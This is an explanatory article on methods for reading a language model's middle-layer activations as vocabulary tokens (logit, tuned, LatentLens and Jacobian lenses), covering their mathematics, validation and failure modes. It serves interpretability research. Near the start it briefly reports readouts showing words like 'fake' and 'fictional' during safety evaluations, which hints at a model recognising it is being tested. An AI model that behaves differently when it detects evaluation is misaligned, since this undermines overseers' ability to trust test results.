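# Reading a language model's middle-layer activations as words: token readouts, how they are checked, and when they mislead

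## Tokens, activations and the idea of reading one as the other

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A token readout takes one of these lists from the middle of the computation and returns the words it most resembles, starting with the closest. Researchers hope these words describe what the model is computing at that point.

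The best-known early version comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried the idea on OpenAI's GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. Interest has grown since, partly because some of the words it produces appear nowhere in what the model reads or writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports readouts that point to a bug in code the model is reading, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations. Whether such a word is evidence about the model or just an artifact of the arithmetic depends on how the comparison works.

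### From text to vectors and back

Language models process text as tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a token as a word or part of a word. Tokens mostly match whole words in English, but less so in other languages. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). A model's vocabulary is its complete list of tokens. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries, and a readout that ranks this vocabulary can return only those entries.

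The model first looks up each token in a table called the input embedding matrix, W_E. Each token has its own row, which is a vector (an ordered list of d numbers). In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600, so the table holds about 80 million numbers. These are learned during training, which tends to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. In word2vec, an older system for making such tables, the nearest neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate", as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show in an earlier draft of the textbook.

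The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

x_1 = x_0 + attention output + feed-forward output

Here x_0 is the token's row from W_E (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position), and x_1 is the state after the first layer. Attention reads x_0 and adds its output to it, and the feed-forward network then reads that sum rather than x_0. The formula omits this detail, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes it. (Each part also rescales its input before using it.) The second layer does the same to x_1, and so on. After 48 layers, the vector is the starting vector plus 96 additions,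 and it still has 1,600 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and the stream's value at a given layer is an activation, written h. A readout reads this activation.

After the last layer, the model has to turn the last activation back into a token. It first applies a final normalisation, which divides the vector by its own scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes. One common version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, but the RMSNorm used in the Llama and Qwen models does not. The model then uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which again holds one vector of d numbers per token. For each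 token, it multiplies the normalised activation by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Some models use a single table for both jobs, so that W_U is the transpose of W_E. This is called tying, and its main advantage is that it saves space. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two tables take up about 73% of all the parameters in the smallest model of the open Pythia family, but only about 9% in the one with 2.8 billion parameters. Tying therefore tends to be used in small models rather than large ones. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma are tied, and so is Alibaba's Qwen3 up to 4 billion parameters. From 8 billion up, Qwen3 has two separate tables, as do Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.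 Tying can also differ between versions within a family, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models.

### Three ways to measure resemblance

Every activation has d numbers, and so does every token's vector in either table. The same formula can therefore combine any token's vector with an activation from any layer, not just the last. Three formulas are commonly used.

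The dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The model uses this calculation to produce logits. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Straight-line distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, so a smaller value means they are more similar.

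The dot product and the cosine can rank tokens differently. For example, an invented model with d = 3 has an activation h = (1, 2, 0) and two tokens, "the" = (3, 3, 3) and "king" = (1, 2, 0.5). The dot product of h with "the" is 1×3 + 2×3 + 0×3 = 9, and with "king" it is 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×0.5 = 5. The lengths of h, "the" and "king" are 2.24, 5.20 and 2.29, so the cosines are 9 / (2.24 × 5.20) = 0.77 for "the" and 5 / (2.24 × 2.29) = 0.98 for "king", which ranks "king" first despite its smaller dot product. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with (3, 6, 0), an activation three times as long in the same direction.

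| Measure | "the" | "king" | Closer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with h | 9 | 5 | "the" |
| Cosine with h | 0.77 | 0.98 | "king" |
| Distance from h | 3.74 | 0.50 | "king" |
| Dot product with 3h | 27 | 15 | "the" |
| Cosine with 3h | 0.77 | 0.98 | "king" |
| Distance from 3h | 4.24 | 4.50 | "the" |

"The" has the largest dot product with h because its vector is long, even though the vector for "king" points in almost the same direction as h. Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, calls this a bias of the dot product towards length. Cosine removes the bias by ignoring length, which You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, considers a weakness wherever length carries meaning. With distance, the nearest token changed when h grew longer without changing direction. This is a problem because the residual stream is a running sum, so its length can change from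 layer to layer.

How much the choice between dot product and cosine matters depends on the table. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against word frequency in OLMo-1B, a small open model, at an early point in its training. In the untied version's W_E, nearly all the vectors had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, so the two measures will mostly agree. In W_U, and in the single table of the tied version, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell for the most common tokens, so the vector for "the" in the toy example is probably too long. The two measures can disagree in these tables. The dot product is the better measure of what the model would output, because a longer vector gives its token a higher logit, while cosine is better for finding which way the activation points.

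With any measure, the last step is to sort the tokens by score. A token's rank is its place in the sorted list, with 1 the best, and the top-k is the first k entries. Ranks make layers and models easy to compare, though even rank 500 is within the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, and the top-ranked token can still have a low score.

### Why equal length is not enough

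Two lists of numbers can have the same length without sharing coordinates. A person's height, weight and age make a list of three numbers, and so do a car's price, mileage and year. You can compute the cosine between these lists, but it is meaningless because height, the first number in one, has nothing to do with price, the first number in the other.

In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors can be nearly perpendicular. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's row in W_E with its vector in W_U in untied OLMo-1B and found an average cosine of 0.012. W_E and W_U also arrange the tokens differently, since the best possible rotation of one onto the other raised the average only to 0.44, and the best linear map of any kind raised it only to 0.57. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also finds largely perpendicular pairs across several untied models.

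A readout has to specify whether it compares an activation with W_E or W_U, because the two comparisons measure different things. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which looks a token up in W_E and sends it straight to W_U. The best such a model can do is predict which token usually follows the current one, so "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama". The W_U vector for "Obama" then has to line up with the W_E row for "Barack", not with the row for "Obama". An activation that resembles a row of W_E looks like a token the model has just read, while one that resembles a vector in W_U would favour that token next if it went straight to the output.

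Tying the input and output tables doesn't remove the problem, because one vector per token then has to serve both purposes. Anyone who searches W_E in a tied model is searching a table that seems to be shaped mostly for output. Lopardo and colleagues found that, after the best linear alignment, the table of tied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied version's output table and 0.53 with its input table.

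The middle layers need not share coordinates with the input or output. *interpreting GPT* illustrates this with a hypothetical model that does exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives and the later layers allow for the rotation. No information is lost and the final output is identical, but the readout breaks. In the toy example, a quarter turn of the first two coordinates takes h from (1, 2, 0) to (2, −1, 0). Its cosine with "king" drops from 0.98 to 0, and "the" now ranks first at 0.26.

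The architecture allows this, but nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect some agreement between neighbouring layers in real models. Each layer adds to what is already there, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones. We still have to measure how much agreement a particular model has, and at what depth.

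### What the words may be about

Even if the coordinates match well enough and a sensible word tops the list, the word could be there for different reasons. One of the prompts in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". A readout taken partway through the computation might return "webs", which is part of the input, "8", which is the coming output, or "spider", which is in neither but names the intermediate step between them.

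A layer's depth gives a rough first guess at what its readout represents. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), the residual stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and the following token in the highest ones. In between, one readout can list the current token, candidates for the next token, and words that are neither. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a logit lens run on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Up to the middle layers, the candidates were words like "been", "not" and "a", which are passable next words after "has". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" makes no sense as the next word, while "legs" fits one word later, after "eight".

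Each of the three kinds of claim needs its own test. A claim about the input can be checked against the prompt, but a word in the prompt may also be the word the model is about to output. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage about what people mean when they "say plasma", which then starts the same phrase again. At the second "say", "plasma" is both an earlier input and the correct next token, so finding it in the readout doesn't show whether the activation reflects the input or the prediction. A fair test of input recovery needs prompt words that the model is unlikely to output next.

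To test whether a readout shows the coming output, we can let the model finish and compare, but it is hard to know how far ahead to look. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," to complete as a rhyming couplet. Their readout already contained "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". If they had checked only the next token, they would have counted "fight" as an error or, worse, as a hidden intermediate step.

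An intermediate step has no text to check against, and it is the easiest of the three to fool oneself about. As the *J-Space* explainer points out, a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the answer. Word order helps a little. Attention only draws on the current and earlier positions, so a "spider" found at "animal" cannot come from the clue about webs, which comes later. But a "spider" found at "webs" is ambiguous. The two words often appear together in ordinary text, which alone may well make their vectors close, so the readout could reflect the input word without any inference.

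*Week 1*, a page of Northeastern University course notes, raises the same doubt about a model translating from French to Chinese whose middle layers read out as English. The model may pass through English on the way, or W_U, after training on mostly English text, may match almost anything to English words. The list would look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires changing the activation and seeing what happens to the answer. Anthropic's researchers did this in the spider example. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, it answered 6.

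## Comparing an activation with a table of word vectors

A direct readout takes the activation h at one layer and one token position, normalises it if the method requires it, scores it against every row of a table and shows the highest-scoring entries. With GPT-2's table, this takes about 80 million multiplications. The model's last step takes the same amount of computation, so it is practical to read every position at every layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third.

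Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LATENTLENS* that the procedure works with any collection of labelled vectors of length d, not only the model's own tables. They compare three: the rows of W_E, the vectors in W_U, and activations saved while the model read ordinary phrases. The choice of table limits what a readout can find. Sorting ranks the entries even when none match well, so a search of the wrong table still returns a full list of words, all of which may be false matches (tokens that rank highly but correspond to nothing the model represents or uses).

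### Input embeddings

The embedding lens compares h with the rows of W_E, usually by cosine similarity. Before the first layer, h is still essentially the token's own row, so the search trivially returns that token. The search is more interesting when it looks for a word that is not in the input.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split questions into single characters. A model that normally receives "natural" as one token then receives seven, and the table's row for "natural" is not used in the input. If a later activation resembles that row anyway, the layers have put the word together from its letters.

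They ran three models on four sets of test questions. At every character, they took the five tokens whose vectors in W_E had the largest dot products with the activation, and pooled these tokens over the whole question. The recovery rate is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear in the pool. The table shows the range over the four question sets, with recovery taken at each model's best layer.

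| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Change with single characters (points) | Tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 to 96.8 | −3.5 to −7.8 | 95.7 to 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 to 95.6 | −2.3 to −9.1 | 51.1 to 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9 to 88.6 | −30.8 to −35.8 | 55.9 to 71.2 |

Pooling makes this count lenient, because a question of 60 characters yields up to 300 candidates and a word counts even if it appears at the wrong letters. When Yang and colleagues accepted a word only at its own letters, the rates fell slightly but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Longer tokens were harder to recover in Qwen, where the rate fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more, and in Llama, where it fell from 89% to 72%. Gemma's rate showed no steady decline.

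Gemma recovered most words in its early layers and kept them. Llama recovered about a quarter early on and most of the others only in its middle to late layers. The timing of recovery seems to matter more than its peak, because Llama's best layer recovered more words than Qwen's on every question set, yet Llama lost over 30 points of accuracy and Qwen lost less than 10. Part of Llama's late rise may come from predictions of coming text, since Llama 3.2 is a tied model and a word that matches in its last layers could be such a prediction. The stricter count guards against some of this, since a prediction of a word should appear just before its letters. Early recovery doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy loss, since Mistral-7B had a recovery curve much like Qwen's but lost 58.4 points on the easiest question set, where Qwen lost 2.3.

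Much of the assembly of letters into words happens through attention between the letters. Recovery fell in all three models when the researchers stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers. When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France" in the question "What is the capital of France?", the probability of "Paris" dropped from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome" had a probability of 0.17. The model still produced capitals, but the information about which country was meant was mostly lost.

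To test whether the models use the recovered words, the same study subtracted each word's direction from the activations at its letters. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late. This is good evidence that Gemma and Llama use the words, but weaker evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, whose input and output embeddings (W_E and W_U) are untied. The readout searched W_E, while the subtraction used vectors from W_U, so the experiment probably removed a different direction from the one the readout found.

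A separate question is how long an ordinary input token stays recognisable. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied a 12-layer BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions and is trained to fill in blanks. Their copy had been trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in W_E and found that the resulting shift in the activations grew with depth, except at the last layer.

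They also listed the nearest input tokens at each layer for the word "ashamed" in one review. Through layer 9, "ashamed" itself came first, and "embarrassed" and "shame" were also on the list. At layer 10 it fell to second place, behind the marker that ends BERT's input, and by layer 11 it had dropped out of the top five. At layer 12 the top five were the end marker, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". When they decoded the whole review from the last layer, more than half of it became "scenery". They attribute this to the extra training, which adapts the last layers to sorting reviews. The layer at which "ashamed" disappears can't be assumed to be the same in other models, because it depends on that training and was measured for only one word in one review.

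The input token falls in the rankings much sooner in GPT-2 than in BERT. In *interpreting GPT*, it often ranked in the hundreds or thousands soon after the first layer, although a rare word such as "plasma" stayed closer to the top. The training tasks may explain the difference, since BERT is trained to restore the word at each position and GPT-2 is trained to predict the next one.

A falling cosine doesn't necessarily mean the token is lost. Krojer and colleagues compared text activations with their own starting vectors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the cosine was often below 0.4 by layer 4. Whether 0.4 is low depends on how similar the table's rows are to each other. In *Representational Capacity*, the average cosine between pairs of input vectors plus two standard deviations is 0.059 for Llama 3 8B and 0.398 for Gemma 2 9B, so a cosine of 0.4 would stand out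 in the Llama table but not in the Gemma one.

### The unembedding matrix

The logit lens sends h through the model's own output step:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

Here norm is the final normalisation. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues derive the formula from the running sum. The model's real output is W_U · norm(h + everything the later layers add), and the logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the output the model would produce if we cut out the remaining layers. At the last layer, no layers remain, so the readout must equal the real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that the two match on every prompt.

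Normalisation can change which token scores highest. In the earlier toy example, h = (1, 2, 0) had a dot product of 9 with "the" = (3, 3, 3) and 5 with "king" = (1, 2, 0.5). If all the learned weights are 1, RMSNorm divides h by 1.29, so the scores become 6.97 and 3.87 and "the" still scores higher. LayerNorm first subtracts the average coordinate, which is 1, and leaves (0, 1, −1). After rescaling, "the" scores 0 and "king" scores 1.84. Both versions turn h and 3h into the same vector, so the activation's length no longer affects the scores, although the lengths of the vectors in W_U still do.

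nostalgebraist's 2020 post applied this to GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland". Then came words of roughly the right kind, and after them better guesses. Following "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". Following "an aut", the readout went from "oreceptor" to "oregressive", which is correct. By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally choose was usually already near the top of the list. That token could still be wrong: after "model with 175", the readout moved from "million" to a comma, where the paper has "billion". The logit lens follows the model's answer, whether or not it is the right one.

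The logit lens worked far less well on GPT-Neo, a family of open models released the following year. In a forum comment summarising nostalgebraist's later tests, the researcher Aryaman Arora says the lens gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, with somewhat better results in the larger versions. Belrose and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version with a variant of the lens, also nostalgebraist's, that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and the activation being read. They found nothing interpretable before layer 21.

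Part of the reason may be that GPT-Neo's input vectors nearly all point the same way. Arora measured an average cosine of 0.960 between the input vectors of the smallest GPT-Neo, compared with 0.225 for the smallest GPT-2. When vectors are this closely aligned, their dot products depend mostly on their lengths. If each input vector is scored against its model's whole table, nearly every token in GPT-2 is its own best match, while in GPT-Neo the best match is always the longest vector.

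The lens fails differently in other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, so a word from W_U is not always a prediction. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two would agree for every token. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits, while the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. This means some tokens rank too high at a given layer regardless of the text.

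Recent measurements mostly find that activations become readable as words near the last layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested the logit lens on a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. The lens ranked the correct next token first 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 10.8% after the seventh, 22.7% after the ninth and 39.0% after the last, which is the model's own accuracy. The layer at which the correct token ranked first varied widely between prompts. "Lincoln" already ranked first after "Abraham" at the first layer, whereas "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, ranked first only at the last.

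*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test, checking whether the model's final choice is among the lens's top three. In Kimi-Audio the rate was zero before layer 19 and close to 100% soon after layer 21. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 40% in its middle layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) notes that when the task is to answer A or B, the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of either letter. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reads only the last ten layers.

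A layer's activations may contain the answer even when the logit lens doesn't show it. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations to pick the correct option in analogy questions. The classifier typically found the answer at earlier layers than the logit lens did. Some of what the lens misses is therefore present in a form that doesn't match W_U, and a learned correction for each layer can recover part of it.

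### Words in context

W_E and W_U hold one vector per token, but a word's middle-layer activation also depends on the words before it, so "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings". Krojer and colleagues therefore built LatentLens, which uses a table of middle-layer activations.

LatentLens builds its table by running each model over 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of descriptions of parts of images. It saves activations at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per token at each layer. To read a new activation, it finds the saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, from any of the eight layers, and returns the phrases they came from. One returned phrase is "stone tower with gold clocks", where the matching vector was saved at "clocks". Building the table took about 13 hours and 26 GB of storage per model, and a search takes about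 29 milliseconds per image.

The researchers also tested this comparison on images. In a vision-language model, an encoder divides the image into patches, and a small network called the connector turns each patch into a vector of length d. These vectors pass through the language model's layers as text token vectors do. Because they don't come from W_E, there is no correct token to check the readout against, so someone has to compare it with the patch itself.

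Krojer and colleagues paired three language models with three image encoders and trained only the connector. They then read 100 random patches per pairing at nine layers. For each judgment, OpenAI's GPT-5 was given the image with the patch outlined and the top five words from one of the readouts. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in it, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

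| Readout | Patches judged interpretable, early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | OLMo 34–62%, Llama 3 20–50%, Qwen2 under 20% | Same ranges |
| Logit lens | Under 25% | OLMo 60–80%, still low in three of the other six pairings |
| LatentLens | 60–85% | 60–85%, but about 53% for some OLMo pairings at the last layer |

Averaged over all layers, and with six ready-made vision-language models included, the shares were 68% for LatentLens, 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. For a randomly drawn patch at layer 16 of OLMo, LatentLens returned "man with balding head standing near cart", the embedding lens returned "him", "men" and "Boys", and the logit lens returned "minority", "mostly" and "oya". LatentLens's advantage was largest in the early and middle layers. Near the end of OLMo, the logit lens did about as well.

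The saved vectors also show why W_E did poorly in several of these models. Image vectors entering OLMo before its first layer were mostly closest to text activations from layer 8. In one Qwen2 pairing, the closest text activations came from layer 16, whatever the depth of the image vectors. The connector seems to produce vectors that resemble words the model has already processed in context, so the input table is the wrong set of vectors to compare them with.

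LatentLens had an advantage because its table holds only words that people use to describe pictures. The other two readouts searched the full vocabulary, including fragments of computer code, so a chance match from LatentLens is more likely to suit an image. In one of the study's controls, only about 12% of patches passed after 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, so coming from a caption isn't enough for a word to pass. In another, the researchers trained a connector to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. About 38% of patches still passed, on a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside", so some of the 68% may also have passed on vague words.

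The exact words are not very stable either. Retraining the connector from a different random start left the share almost unchanged, but on average only 2.5 of the top five tokens for a patch stayed the same. LatentLens also did worse on two of the larger ready-made models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, averaging 33% to 35%. The researchers say they have not tested whether the models use what LatentLens finds.

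### Matching the table to the target

Changing the table can change which word is read from the same activation. On a patch from an image of written text, LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the image, while the logit lens returned "potato". Both readings are reasonable, since "couch" is the current word and "potato" is a likely next word.

W_E is the natural table for reading the model's input text, and it works best in the early layers. The number of layers where it works has to be measured for each model, because "ashamed" lasted for nine layers in BERT, while GPT-2's input tokens dropped in the ranking almost at once. In deeper layers, or for inputs such as images that have no row in W_E, saved activations are a better choice if the saved phrases cover the subject.

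W_U is the right table for reading the coming output because the model itself uses it to produce that output. A sensible layer to start from is the one where the lens begins to agree with the final output on a sample of prompts. In Kimi-Audio, this was around layer 21. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks the probability of a word that the prompt tells the model to avoid, and reports that it stayed near zero until layer 22 of 28.

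In tied models these two choices collapse into one, which leaves only depth and position to separate input words from predictions.

None of the three tables is made specifically for intermediate reasoning steps. Comparing an activation with W_U sometimes reveals such a step, as it did with "spider" in Gemma 3 4B, but only if the model represents the step in nearly the same coordinates as an output. Saved activations are promising for this purpose because they come from the right depth, but the LatentLens comparison covers image patches, not reasoning over text. With any of the three tables, a missing word is weak evidence that the information is absent. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top tokens.

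## Correcting for the change of coordinates between layers

The logit lens treats an activation from layer 10 as if it had already reached the last layer. The rotation example showed one way this can fail. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that later layers can also amplify a direction or mix it with others, and that only the last layers have to line up with W_U. A vector that leads to "Texas" when it occurs at layer 10 may therefore lead to a different word, or to none, when it occurs at the last layer.

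*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) measured how large the change is in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For each of 203 words, it compared the word's vector in W_U with the direction that, at a given layer, most raises the word's final score on average. The mean cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33.

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that it tells us very little about this problem that the activation at layer 10 is still part of the running sum at the end. If we add a vector v at layer 10, the last activation doesn't just change by v, because every later layer now receives a different input and makes a different contribution.

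Suppose a later layer subtracts whatever part of a coordinate x exceeds 3. Raising x from 2 to 3 then raises its final value by 1, but raising x from 3 to 4 doesn't change the final value. The final value is a sum of contributions in both cases, so knowing that it is a sum doesn't help predict the effect of changing x.

Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. He accepts that additive methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easier to learn. But he argues that the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will, so we have to judge a lens by its results. This also applies to the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which both replace all the remaining layers with a single matrix.

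### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identified two separate faults in the logit lens. First, it assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, although they may add a similar vector on almost every prompt. Second, the coordinates drift. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of which coordinates vary together became less similar the more layers lay between two activations. The tuned lens corrects the first fault with a vector b_l and the second with a d × d matrix A_l, both learned separately for each layer l:

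tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h + b_l))

Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a constant vector is called an affine map. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.56 million entries, whereas learning a new W_U for each layer would take 80 million entries per layer.

To train the lens, the researchers ran the model on ordinary text without changing the model itself. At each position they compared the lens's probabilities q with the model's final probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

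KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the model gives "eight" a probability of 1 and the lens gives it 0.25, the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. Training started with A_l as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and then adjusted A_l and b_l over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target was the model's own output, not the correct next word, so learning facts that the model hadn't learned would not have reduced the divergence.

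In 2023 tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave readable predictions well before layer 21, while the logit lens had given none until that layer. It also greatly reduced the logit lens's 4-to-5-bit bias towards certain tokens. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and divergence increased by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

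A readout can predict the output well without describing the activation well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Anthropic's own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens had learned which activations tend to come before which outputs, so it showed the likely answer early. Intermediate words such as "Mars" sometimes appeared in its list, but at lower ranks.

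In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens hardly used the activation to improve on the logit lens. Removing b_l made the two readouts almost identical. Since b_l is the same for every prompt, it can only favor some tokens over others in general.

The tuned lens doesn't always hide intermediate steps. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". Through the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit at layer 5 decodes to "opposite", while the logit lens shows the relevant components only at layers 9 to 11. The paper decodes the outputs of individual components instead of the whole activation, which may be why the answer didn't obscure the intermediate step.

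Better prediction doesn't always help with other tasks either. Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens on image patches in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. It raised the share of interpretable patches by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector would change the answer most. The logit lens identified the best or nearly the best layer in four of five task families, and the tuned lens did so in one. For analogies, the tuned lens was off by only three layers, but adding the vector at the layer it picked had only 8% of the effect possible at the best layer.

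### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a lens based on cause and effect. Take the activation h_l,t at layer l and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry this change to the final activation at the same position, and attention also carries it to later positions. If t′ is t or any later position, then for a small enough δ:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) · δ

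The term in brackets is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. It has d rows and d columns, and the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which coordinate i of the final activation changes as coordinate j of the middle one changes. Every prompt and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The Jacobian lens averages them into one matrix per layer:

J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

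It then applies this matrix before the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

The logit lens is the special case where J_l is the identity matrix I, so that J_l h = h. This would be the correct Jacobian at the current position if the later layers added the same constant whatever the value of h, because the derivative of h + constant with respect to h is I.

In the earlier toy model, a quarter turn changed h = (1, 2, 0) into (2, −1, 0), which has a cosine of 0 with "king". If the later layers undo this rotation, their Jacobian is the matrix with rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The correction multiplies (2, −1, 0) by this matrix, which gives (1, 2, 0) and returns the cosine with "king" to 0.98. Real layers do more than rotate, so the correction recovers h only approximately.

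The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, called the token's J-lens vector. If u is the token's vector in W_U, the token's score before normalisation is u · (J_l h). This equals (J_lᵀu) · h, where J_lᵀ is J_l with its rows and columns exchanged, and J_lᵀu is the J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that this vector is the steepest direction for raising the token's average score, because the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average. This holds only for small changes.

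Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, since each backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published code differs slightly from the formula, in that it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, summing only rescales J_l, and the final normalisation removes the difference. Skipping the early positions can matter much more, as one of the replications below shows.

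### What survives the averaging

A Jacobian from a single prompt describes how the model uses a direction in that context. After "The opposite of hot is", more "hot" in the activation may push the model towards "cold", while elsewhere it may push towards "hot" or "weather". Averaging across prompts reduces effects that depend on context and keeps those that recur. Anthropic's researchers wanted the recurring effects because they show what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output.

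Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v of length 1 into three factors:

length of J_l v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

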